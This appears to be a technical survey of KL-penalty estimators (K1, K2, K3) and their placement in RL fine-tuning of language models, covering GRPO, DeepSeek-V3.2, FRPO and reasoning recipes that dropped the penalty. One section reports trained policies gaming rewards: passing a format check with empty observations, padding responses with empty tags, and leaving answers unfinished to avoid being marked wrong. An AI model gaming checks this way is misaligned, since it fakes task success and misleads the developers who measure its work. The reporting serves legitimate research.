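Tang and Munos argue that the pull from K3 in the loss is an accident of variance reduction. Schulman's control variate can carry any weight λ:

K_λ = −log r + λ · (r − 1).

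Every λ gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence, and λ = 1 is K3. But differentiating K_λ gives λ times the forward-KL gradient on average, because the gradient of −log r averages to zero. So λ, which is meant only to reduce noise, also sets the strength of the penalty. In the "yes" and "no" example with the policy at 0.9, λ ≈ 0.49 removes the noise, and every sample gives 0.368. A developer who chose this λ for accuracy and then differentiated the estimate would unknowingly apply about half the penalty that K3 gives.

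In an experiment with 100 outcomes, the error of the gradient from K3 in the loss levelled off as the number of samples grew, while the error of the gradient from K1 in the reward kept falling. A policy trained with K3 in the loss settled near the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

The direction of the KL hardly matters when the policy is close to the reference, because both directions then have nearly the same gradient. If the policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.12 and the reference gives it 0.1, the gradients are 0.022 and 0.020.

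### From one token to a whole response

A whole response behaves like a single token drawn from a gigantic vocabulary, so the same derivation applies. Its K1 and its log-probability are both sums over its tokens, and multiplying the two sums pairs every token's gradient with every token's K1. Pairs in which the K1 belongs to an earlier token average to zero, because that value was settled before the later token was drawn. This leaves

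∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t) · Σ_{s≥t} K1_s ],

where K1_s is the log-ratio at token s. For a response of 1,000 tokens, dropping the earlier ones removes 499,500 of a million products. They contribute only noise.

A token-level loss such as GRPO's keeps only the s = t terms of the inner sum, so it ignores a token's effect on the divergence at later positions. This is true even if the loss uses K2, whose gradient at each position is correct, or the exact sum over the vocabulary. Tang and Munos found losses of this kind in the open-source projects TRL and Open Instruct.

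The share of the gradient that a token-level loss leaves out depends on what follows the token. In the two-token example, the first token's own divergence contributes 0.198 to the gradient with respect to the log-odds of "yes". The extra 0.368 nats that follow "yes" contribute 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.368, or 0.033, so a token-level loss leaves out about a seventh of the gradient. If the extra divergence after "yes" were 5 nats instead, the loss would leave out 0.45, more than twice the 0.198 it keeps.

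With K3, the token-level loss gives the gradient of the forward KL between the two next-token distributions at each position, but the text before that position comes from the policy. The forward KL between whole responses would average over text from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the update isn't even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. Such updates aren't guaranteed to steadily lower any single quantity, which Shah and colleagues regard as likely to cause instability.

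The correct sequence gradient is noisy because each token's gradient is multiplied by a sum over thousands of tokens. Tang and Munos describe two remedies. One subtracts the average total K1 of the other responses in the batch from each response's total, as a reward baseline does with rewards. The other keeps only the later tokens' K1 values, as in the formula above. Combining them is hard because a good baseline for the remaining divergence at each token is difficult to compute. When K1 is in the reward, a method that subtracts the group's average reward also subtracts the average KL.

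### Samples from an older policy

So far the samples have come from the current policy π, but after the first gradient step on a batch they come from the older policy π_old. An average over π equals a weighted average over π_old, E_π[f] = E_old[w · f], where w = π(a)/π_old(a), so each estimate needs the weight w.

Leaving out the importance weight π/π_old distorts the estimate. Suppose that, for a yes-or-no answer, π_old and the reference both assign "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the policy has since moved to 0.9. Averaged over samples from π_old without the weight, K1 comes to −0.51, although a KL divergence cannot be negative, and K3 comes to 1.27. With the weight, both average to the true value of 0.368.

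Reusing samples from an older policy π_old also distorts the gradient. On fresh samples, including K1 in the loss only adds noise that averages to zero. On samples from π_old, its average gradient is E_old[∇log π], which equals −∇KL(π_old‖π). Minimizing this loss therefore pushes the policy away from π_old, and the gradient still doesn't depend on π_ref.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identified the missing weight in GRPO's penalty and proposed w · K3 as the correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the same formula. The correction does more than adjust for old samples, provided that automatic differentiation runs through the weight as well:

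∇(w · K3) = w · K3 · ∇log π + w · ∇K3
= w · [(r − 1 − log r) + (1 − r)] · ∇log π
= −w · log r · ∇log π.

The r terms cancel, and averaging over π_old leaves E_π[−log r · ∇log π], the reverse-KL gradient at that token. Because the weight depends on the policy, differentiating it restores the gradient term from the sampling distribution, which an unweighted loss omits. This matters even at the first step on a fresh batch, when every weight equals 1. The loss then has the same value as GRPO's, but its gradient is that of the reverse KL instead of the forward KL.

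If the software holds the weight fixed, w · K3 gives the forward-KL gradient after all. The right treatment of the weight differs from one estimator to another:

| Estimator in the loss | Gradient if the weight is held fixed | Gradient if the weight is differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| w · K1 | Zero on average | Reverse KL, with some added noise |
| w · K2 | Reverse KL | Gradient of K2's own biased average |
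| w · K3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |

The gradient of w · K1 contains an extra term, w · ∇log π, which averages to zero but adds noise. The control variate r − 1 in K3 cancels this term exactly, so here it reduces variance without changing the target.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the change by describing how plain K3 behaves when the policy makes a token far less likely than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives a token probability 0.5, π_old gave it 0.01 and the policy now gives it 0.001. Plain K3 puts a coefficient of −499 on that token, so a single sample of it could dominate the batch. With the differentiated weight, the coefficient is 0.1 × −6.2, or −0.62. The DeepSeek team says such unbounded weights cause noisy updates that build up and destabilize training.

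Zhang and colleagues also derive the losses for the case where π_old is both the sampling policy and the reference. The reverse-KL loss is then w · log w − w, which is w · K3 up to a constant. The forward-KL loss is w − log w − 1, which is K3 with the ratio inverted. It needs no correction because it averages over samples from the reference, whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy.

#### What the token weight leaves out

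The derivation for w · K3 takes the text before the token as given. In a real batch, π_old wrote that text too, so its probability under the current policy has changed. An exact correction would multiply the KL estimate at token t by the product of the ratios of all tokens up to t:

W_t = w_1 · w_2 · … · w_t.

Differentiating W_t also restores each token's effect on later divergence, because each token's ratio appears in the weight of every later token. Using w_t alone drops both corrections. The DeepSeek-V3.2 penalty therefore has the right gradient for the reverse KL at each token, but not for the reverse KL of the whole response. This is true even on a fresh batch.

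The full product of ratios is impractical because it varies so much that a few responses would determine the whole update. With 1,000 ratios, the product is about 21,000 if each is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if each is 0.99. Shah and colleagues note that practical recipes with the KL in the reward use token-level ratios instead, so in off-policy training none of the placements of the KL term they study gives an unbiased sequence-level gradient.

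K1 in the reward still has two advantages here. PPO multiplies the combined signal, reward minus penalty, by its clipped ratio, so the penalty gets the same correction as the reward without extra code, as Liu and colleagues observe. The penalty on later tokens also still counts against an earlier choice. If the implementation stores the log-ratio when it samples the response, it stores log(π_old/π_ref), so later steps on the batch use a slightly outdated penalty. This omits the gradient of KL(π‖π_old), which is small when the updates are small.

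K2 offers another route. Consider samples from any fixed source and the objective

(R − b) · log(π/π_ref) − (β/2) · [log(π/π_ref)]²

for each sampled response. It is largest when log(π/π_ref) = (R − b)/β. If b equals β · log Z, this is the tilted optimum of the original objective, whichever policy produced the samples. Tang and Munos cite results that the squared log-ratio is the only regularizer with this property. The squared loss attributed to the Kimi models has the same form, but measures the log-ratio from the most recent policy instead of a fixed reference.

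### Why papers disagree about whether K3 is unbiased

Much of the disagreement comes from using "unbiased" for both the value of an estimator and its gradient. DeepSeekMath adopted K3 because Schulman had described it as unbiased, and Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't make it a good training loss. K3 gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence when the samples come from the current policy and the policy can produce every token that the reference can. When K3 is used as a penalty in the loss, however, its gradient is biased because it follows the forward KL. K2 gives a biased value but an unbiased gradient.

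*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes its weighted K3 as an unbiased estimate whose gradient also "becomes unbiased". This is accurate for one token with the preceding text held fixed, but the gradient is biased if the target is the divergence between whole responses, as Shah and colleagues define it.

Zhang and colleagues show in addition that the average of K3 equals the unnormalized KL, a version of the divergence for distributions whose probabilities need not sum to 1:

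Σ π · log(π/π_ref) + Σ (π_ref − π).

They treat K3 as a legitimate member of a family of penalties, whereas Tang and Munos call differentiating it a bug. The identity is correct, but it concerns the average of K3 and doesn't justify GRPO's gradient. For a language model the second sum is zero, so the unnormalized reverse KL has the same value and gradient as the ordinary one, while differentiating plain K3 in the loss gives a different gradient. Forward KL is still a reasonable penalty, but a developer who wants it should choose β with the forward-KL optimum in mind.

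An estimator's accuracy matters for monitoring, where no gradient is involved. A run can log K3, which is much less noisy than K1 while the policy is near the reference, and still train with K1 in the reward.

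## What changing the estimator and its placement does in training

A penalty with the wrong gradient may still work if it pulls the policy in roughly the right direction. Shah and colleagues tested this by training the same models with K1 and with K3, placing each estimator either in the reward or in the loss.

### Four settings on mathematics problems

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. Both were fine-tuned on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The policy wrote five responses to each question, and a response's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other four. The original model was the reference, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. In later experiments, the samples came from older versions of the policy.

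| Setting | Average gradient of the penalty on fresh samples | Training on fresh samples | Training on samples from older policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable | Stable |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), at each token | Stable but weaker | Stable but weaker |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
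| No penalty | None | Stable | Unstable |

In theory, the runs with K1 in the loss should have matched runs without a penalty. Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of 0.1. Stable runs were about as accurate as a run without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suspect that the extra term averages to zero but adds enough noise to disrupt training.

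An example shows the size of that noise. The policy gradient multiplies each sampled token's ∇log π by the response's advantage, and differentiating β · K1 subtracts β from that multiplier. Suppose two of the five responses are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.5. At β = 1, the multipliers become −0.25 and −1.5, so the update pushes down every sampled token, including those in the correct responses. Correct responses gain probability only because the update pushes the wrong ones down harder, and the noise takes many samples to average out.

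K3 in the reward was worse, and accuracy collapsed at every β in both models. This fits the calculation that K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference once the two are far enough apart.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two settings that trained stably, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss. They trained Qwen for 250 steps and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. They averaged accuracy over 32 sampled answers per question and three random seeds. K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy on every test.

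| Model | Average relative gain on mathematics | Average relative gain on the science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, β = 0.05 | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise an accuracy of 40% to about 48%. Shah and colleagues emphasize the benefit outside the training task, but only Qwen gained more there. Llama gained more on mathematics, and two models are too few to tell which pattern is typical.

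Raising β lowered accuracy in both stable settings. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running the code. At β = 0.1, every version of the penalty did worse than no penalty. For training with fresh samples and an automatic checker, these experiments show which penalty lowers accuracy less, but they give no reason to add one.

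### Gradient or strength?

One follow-up experiment suggests that the gradient matters. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps at β = 0.1, including runs that used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient. K1 in the reward alone, K1 in both places and K3 in both places all beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward alone was best on mathematics, while K3 in both places was best on the science questions.

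This result also suggests that the collapse with K3 in the reward more likely came from bias than from the combination of bias and noise that Shah and colleagues blame. Putting K3 in both places removes the bias but keeps the noisy reward term, and those runs did well. However, 150 steps might be too few for a slower collapse to appear.

Another weakness of the comparison between K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss is that the same β may not restrain the policy equally in both. If K3 in the loss restrained the policy more at β = 0.05, it would score worse for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues measured the trained policies and found lower forward KL with K3 in the loss and lower entropy with K1 in the reward. The forward-KL result is little evidence about strength, since K3 in the loss targets forward KL. The entropy result may matter more, because the test answers were sampled at a temperature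 of 1, where a policy with lower entropy makes fewer random mistakes. Shah and colleagues say that neither measurement directly explains the gap in accuracy.

Tang and Munos controlled for the strength of the penalty by comparing policies at equal divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the MATH questions and plotted its training reward against KL(π‖π_ref). Putting K1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given divergence at every β, as expected of a term that doesn't penalize divergence. K3 in the loss and the correct reverse-KL gradient gave similar curves. Tang and Munos suspect this is because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were almost equal.

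If the two penalties give the same reward at the same divergence, part of the gap that Shah and colleagues found may come from runs that ended at different points on the same reward-divergence curve. A smaller β might then have helped K3 in the loss close the gap, but they tried no β below 0.05 on fresh samples. The results don't strictly conflict, because Tang and Munos measured reward on the training questions, while Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on new ones.

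### Far from the reference

The choice of gradient matters much more when the policy is far from the reference. Tang and Munos showed this first with a table of 100 outcomes, where they used only the penalty, with no reward, to bring a distant policy back. The correct gradient brought it back. K3 in the loss also lowered the divergence, but more slowly. With K1 in the loss, the divergence grew, probably because the update was pure noise and the policy drifted at random.

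They repeated the test on language models through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote responses to the MATH questions, and training minimized its reverse KL from a 70-billion-parameter reference model. With K3 in the loss, training made little progress. A loss with the correct gradient at each token steadily lowered the divergence, and the gradient for whole responses, which also counts a token's effect on later divergence, lowered it faster. Subtracting the average of the other responses and dropping the terms from earlier tokens, the two standard ways of reducing noise, each helped further.

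K3 probably failed because it pulls only weakly on text that is unlikely under the large model, where its multiplier on ∇log π levels off at 1. Early in training, the small model generates a lot of text that is very unlikely under the large model, and K3 pulls on this text hardly more than on slightly unlikely text.

This is a harsh test of K3 because the experiment measured the reverse KL, which K3 in the loss doesn't minimize, so it doesn't show that the small model became a worse imitator by every measure. But it suggests that the choice could matter in long reinforcement learning runs, where the policy may move far from its reference. Tang and Munos raise that possibility but don't test it.

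### K2 in a diffusion language model

Liu, Liu and colleagues show that on fresh samples K2 in the loss has the same gradient as K1 in the reward, so training with either should give similar results. Shah and colleagues left K2 out because they studied only estimators whose value is an unbiased estimate of the KL.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests K2 on a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. Such a model has no probability for "the next token", so the usual token-level penalty doesn't apply. The paper instead treats the whole response as a single action and replaces its exact log-probability with a lower bound that can be estimated.

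They trained on Sudoku puzzles with each of the three estimators in the loss:

- With K2, the reward rose steadily and ended highest.
- With K1, the reward rose at first, fluctuated violently and then fell to zero midway through training.
- With K3, the reward stayed low throughout.

K1 failed, as the theory predicts. Ou and colleagues also updated the policy eight times on each batch, which may have made the failure worse, since K1 in the loss pushes the policy away from the version that generated the samples.

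K3 fails because it contains the probability ratio itself, which can be enormous for a whole response. If the policy makes a response 10 nats less likely than the reference does, K3 multiplies ∇log π by about −22,000, while K2 multiplies it by −10.

Ordinary language model training avoids most of this because it applies K3 one token at a time, where ratios are much smaller. The Sudoku result is good evidence against using K3 on whole responses, but it isn't evidence that GRPO's usual penalty is unstable. Shah and colleagues found that penalty stable.

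### Samples from older policies

Large training runs are often asynchronous. Some machines keep generating responses while others update the policy, which saves time but leaves the samples several updates old. With such old samples, none of the four settings gives an unbiased gradient for the divergence between whole responses, so Shah and colleagues treated the choice among them as an empirical question.

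The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The delays were 5, 10 and 20 updates, and β was 0.005. The policy generated 16 responses per prompt, each up to 4,096 tokens long.

Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss. It was unstable with no penalty, with K1 in the loss and with K3 in the reward. The same pattern appeared for Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH with a delay of 10, where K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss on every test.

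Reusing a batch has the same effect, but milder. Shah and colleagues split batches of 1,024 into four parts and updated the policy on each in turn, so the later parts came from a slightly outdated policy. K1 in the reward stayed stable, while K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward were even more unstable than on fresh samples.

The asynchronous runs give the strongest evidence for a penalty in this group of experiments, because training was unstable without one. They also show a very small β can be enough. At β = 0.005, the reward for a correct answer equals the penalty for 200 nats of divergence, so the penalty barely changes which policy is best. It probably helps by opposing random drift, and it may also keep the current policy closer to the older versions that generated the samples.

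However, a fixed reference can hold back later progress. Shah and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues, say that regular reference resets, which replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. They did not test this.

### When K1 in the reward collapses

Every run in which K1 in the reward did well subtracted a baseline from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with the original GRPO, and K1 in the reward collapsed on all three.

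They trace the problem to the objective that GRPO maximizes. Let p be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it turns the gradient of p into

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 · arcsin √p].

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it maximizes 2 · arcsin √p for each question instead of p. If the reward includes the KL estimate, this division also rescales the KL penalty, and the divergence changes the standard deviation.

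The rescaling alone might not be a serious fault, since the balance between reward and penalty within a question stays the same. A more serious fault appears when all the responses to a question are wrong. Suppose there are five such responses. Without a penalty, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. With β = 0.01 and log-ratios of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 nats, subtracting the penalty gives rewards of −0.01 to −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives advantages from +1.41 to −1.41, which come entirely from the penalty.

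These are as large as the advantages from right and wrong answers. In a group with one correct response out of five, the correct one gets +2 and the others −0.5. Making β smaller doesn't help, because it cancels from the numerator and denominator, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero. The penalty would therefore act at full strength on every question that the policy always gets wrong or always gets right, even when the differences in log-ratio are only noise. Yao and colleagues don't single out this case, but it would be enough to ruin a training run.

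They propose to compute GRPO's advantage from the reward alone and subtract the penalty afterwards:

advantage of token t = (R − group average)/(group standard deviation) − β · Σ_{s≥t} K1_s.

The sum includes the divergence at later tokens, which GRPO's usual loss leaves out. The method, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), adds about ten lines of code and needs no extra passes through the model.

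Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. The largest has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. They measured pass@16, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and test set | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MATH500 | 69.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 85.3% |
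| 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 25.8% | 27.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.7B, OlympiadBench | 38.8% | 57.2% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| 4B, MATH500 | 71.0% | 86.2% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 21.1% | 29.4% | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| 4B, OlympiadBench | 52.3% | 64.3% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| 30B, MATH500 | 87.8% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| 30B, AIME 2024 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 51.3% | 63.9% |
| 30B, OlympiadBench | 61.4% | 66.3% | 62.9% | 77.7% |

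FRPO scored highest on all six of Yao and colleagues' test sets for the 30-billion-parameter model, but it beat KL in the loss on only two of them for the 4-billion-parameter model. Compared with no penalty, KL in the loss added 17 points on AIME 2024 for the 4-billion-parameter model but lowered every score for the largest model.

Some of this may come from noise or differences in tuning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the scores on it have standard deviations of roughly 3 to 4 points. The settings tables list β = 0.01 for FRPO and no β for the baselines, so it is unclear how thoroughly KL in the loss was tuned.

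FRPO also kept the largest model's entropy higher than the other methods did. Shah and colleagues found the opposite, with K1 in the reward giving lower entropy than K3 in the loss. The two experiments used different coefficients, baselines and models, and neither isolates the cause. The choice of measure also matters, since pass@16 favors a policy that tries varied solutions, unlike the average accuracy that Shah and colleagues report.

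Yao and colleagues argue that K3 is a poor signal for assigning credit because it is never negative and so always counts against the earlier tokens. K1 did better in their training curves for the smallest model, but the final scores were mixed. K3 scored 84.8% on MATH500, close to K1's 85.3%, and 32.2% on AIME 2024, above K1's 27.0%. Training did not collapse, although it did in every run where Shah and colleagues put K3 in the reward, which gives nearly the same signal. The smallest β in their runs on fresh samples was 0.05, five times the value Yao and colleagues used, so the collapse may depend on a large β. Subtracting an estimate of the average future KL, which Yao and colleagues expected to help K3, lowered its MATH500 score to 68.3%.

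### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Shah and colleagues' runs lasted 150 to 350 steps. Most of the tasks were math problems, with some puzzles and short programs, and the reward came from an automatic check in every reinforcement learning experiment.

None of them used a reward model trained on human preferences, which is where forward KL's weaker protection against reward hacking should matter most. None used responses longer than 8,192 tokens either. The part that token-level losses leave out can grow with length, so longer reasoning might widen the gap between K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss.

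### Settings in training libraries

Most developers use a library's KL penalty instead of writing their own, so the library's options determine which gradient a run follows. Shah and colleagues list the options that put K1 in the reward in three open-source libraries.

| Library | How to get K1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| verl | Turn on KL in the reward and set the penalty type to "kl" |
| OpenRLHF | Leave the KL-loss option off and set the estimator to "k1" |
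| SkyRL | Turn on KL in the reward and set the estimator to "k1" |

OpenRLHF puts the KL penalty in the reward unless a developer selects a KL loss. Liu and colleagues published their code, which puts the K2 estimator in the loss, as a proposed change to the library.

verl also has an estimator called "k3+", which Yao and colleagues describe. It reports the value of K3 but passes back the gradient of K2:

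K2 − stop(K2) + stop(K3),

where stop(·) tells the software to treat a quantity as a fixed number. The two K2 terms cancel in the value and leave K3, while only the first K2 contributes a gradient. A developer gets K3's low-noise reading for monitoring and the correct reverse-KL gradient at each token, provided the samples are fresh. The effect of a token on later divergence is still missing.

Developers can't infer much about the gradient from an option's name, since "k1" is the best choice in the reward but useless in the loss. They can check for the worst mistake by repeating the test that Tang and Munos ran on their table of outcomes, starting from a policy some distance from the reference, setting every reward to zero, and training. If the divergence doesn't fall, the penalty isn't working. Passing the test doesn't show that the gradient is the intended one, because k3 in the loss would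 also pass, as both directions of KL reach their minimum at the reference.

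## Reasoning recipes that drop the penalty

In 2025, many teams that trained reasoning models set β to zero, which makes the choice of estimator and its placement irrelevant.

### How the KL term disappeared

GRPO originally included the penalty, and DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04 in 2024. DeepSeek used GRPO again for its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. For one version, R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. By March, some of the teams trying to reproduce the result had removed the KL term.

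*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty. In training on human preferences, the goal is to improve a model's behavior without moving it far from where it started. A model that learns to write long chains of thought can end up very far from its starting point, so the paper calls the restriction "not necessary". Its recipe took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model and twice as many training steps.

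In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO on the same base model with no KL term in the reward or the loss. They contrast this with DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, which used KL regularization. Their model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 after about a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek's.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists several more recipes without the KL penalty, including MiMo, SRPO and Dr. GRPO, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced. It also names two recipes, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and reported substantial gains. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained many different base models, kept it too. Later that year, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) and Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) both removed the penalty. NVIDIA kept a very small one in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes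 its prolonged reinforcement learning method, ProRL.

| Recipe | Date | KL penalty | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | Kept, β = 0.04 | Part of the original GRPO objective |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | Dropped | Long reasoning can take the model far from its starting point |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, by Hu and colleagues | March 2025 | Dropped | It slows training, uses compute and needs tuning |
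| Dr. GRPO | March 2025 | Dropped, according to the survey | None reported in the survey |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | March 2025 | Kept in the objective | It limits departure from the reference |
| Liao and colleagues | April 2025 | Kept, β = 0.0001 | Training collapsed without it |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | May 2025 | Dropped | It pulled the policy back to the reference |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | Dropped | The policy diverges anyway, and a reference copy costs compute |
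| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | Kept, β = 0.0001 | It stabilizes training and preserves entropy |
| GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 | 2025 | Dropped, according to Ackermann and colleagues | To let the policy move further from the base model |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Kept, strength varies by domain | Different domains benefit from different strengths |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | Dropped, according to Lambert | Lambert's own argument is that automatic checks are harder to exploit |

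The Kimi models are hard to place in this table. Ackermann and colleagues list a 2025 Kimi report among those that kept the penalty for stability, while Lambert says that the models from K2 to K3 train without a penalty or a reference model. The published Kimi method limits each update but has no fixed reference, so their place depends on whether such a limit counts as a penalty.

These models' scores are weak evidence of what removing the KL penalty did. *DAPO* reports that its score rose from 30% to 50% as the team added techniques one at a time to plain GRPO, but removing the penalty isn't one of the listed steps. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from skipping questions that the policy always or never answered correctly. The result shows that a strong recipe can work without the penalty, but the case for removing it depends on the teams' reasons and the few direct comparisons.

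### Does long reasoning need room to diverge?

*DAPO* and *Magistral* give similar-sounding reasons for dropping the penalty, but they differ on what the penalty does. *DAPO*'s reason implies that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, in which case a penalty on that movement gets in the way. *Magistral* claims that the policy moves far with or without the penalty, which would mean the penalty was too weak to do much harm or good and that removing it mainly saves compute.

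In theory, correct answers alone don't require a large divergence. If the reference solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a policy that always solves it can have a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, regardless of the solutions' length. But to reach that minimum, the policy would have to match the reference's distribution over successful attempts exactly. Training a real network instead changes its general behavior, which affects every response.

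One such habit is pausing to check earlier work. Hu and colleagues counted the responses that contained phrases such as "wait" or "recheck" and found that the correct ones were longer than the average response. Their length and the reward both began to rise faster around step 680 of training. Suppose a policy writes "wait" at 20 points where the reference would do so 1% of the time. Those tokens alone add 20 × ln 100, or about 92 nats, to the KL estimate. With β = 0.04 and the penalty in the reward, they would subtract 3.7 from the reward, while a correct answer adds 1. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, where it doesn't trade off against the reward so directly, but it still discourages each of those tokens.

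The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* gives the clearest evidence that a small penalty can stop progress. The team started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and used it as the reference. They trained in two stages. The first had a shorter maximum response length and used K3 in the loss at β = 0.001. The team then ran the second stage twice from the resulting checkpoint, once with the same β and once with β = 0.

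With the penalty, the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero in the second stage, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little once the policy was again close to the reference. The run without the penalty did better, so the team set β to zero in every stage for its released models. This result contradicts the claim that the policy diverges even with the penalty, at least for this β and starting point.

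The report does not explain why a penalty that had allowed the policy to drift in the first stage pulled it back in the second. The limit on response length may be the cause. An unfinished response earns nothing, and in a related first-stage run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of responses were initially too long. The policy could therefore gain a lot by writing shorter solutions than the reference. The second stage doubled the limit, so shorter solutions gained it less, while the penalty stayed the same. If this is right, the penalty undid a change that had become less useful, and the comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning ability than it seems. The report shows the result only as curves from single runs.

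### What a checker leaves to exploit

Verifiable rewards weaken the original argument for the penalty. Hu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise, with no extra points for format. They argue that such a simple reward leaves no room for hacking, and they found in early experiments that more complicated reward functions left room for it.

Few recipes use a reward this simple. Liao and colleagues trained models to answer questions about videos of rooms, and one version had to write down its observations before answering. A format check rewarded the right structure, but the policy sometimes passed it with the observations left empty. When the team added a reward for length, the policy padded some responses with extra empty tags. Their default settings included a KL penalty with β = 0.0001, so a small KL term evidently does not prevent this kind of hack.

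Excluding unfinished responses from training can also create a loophole. The Skywork team tried this because a solution that was cut off might have been correct. Accuracy on finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished responses also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. The policy had in effect learned to leave responses unfinished to avoid being marked wrong. The problem went away when the team went back to counting unfinished responses as failures.

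NVIDIA's run with β = 0.0001 developed a similar fault. Partway through training, responses suddenly became much longer because the model kept repeating its answer instead of stopping. The team fixed this by penalizing responses that didn't end properly. In these cases, changing the reward solved the problem by targeting the specific fault, which a KL penalty can't do because it applies to every departure from the reference model.

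Ackermann and colleagues argue that training can go wrong even when the reward only checks correctness. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on the MATH problems without a penalty and grouped the test questions by how often the original model solved them. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Over the same periods, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9%. They describe this as hacking the reward by concentrating on easy questions.

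That label does not fit well, since every point came from a correct answer. But the later gains came only in the easiest of the five groups. Between step 250 and step 1,000, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in the other four, though all four stayed above their starting accuracy. The MATH experiment compared the unpenalized run with one that used gradient regularization, not a KL penalty, so it does not show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the decline.

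### How much it slows learning

Learning speed is the reason with the most direct evidence. In Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs with a rule-based reward, the penalty cut the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. The standard deviations over three random seeds were 0.3 and 1.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy lost only half a point.

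These runs used an untuned β of 0.05, which is 500 times the 0.0001 used in *Scaling Up RL*. They show that a strong penalty can hold back a small model that starts out weak, but not how much the smaller value would have hurt performance.

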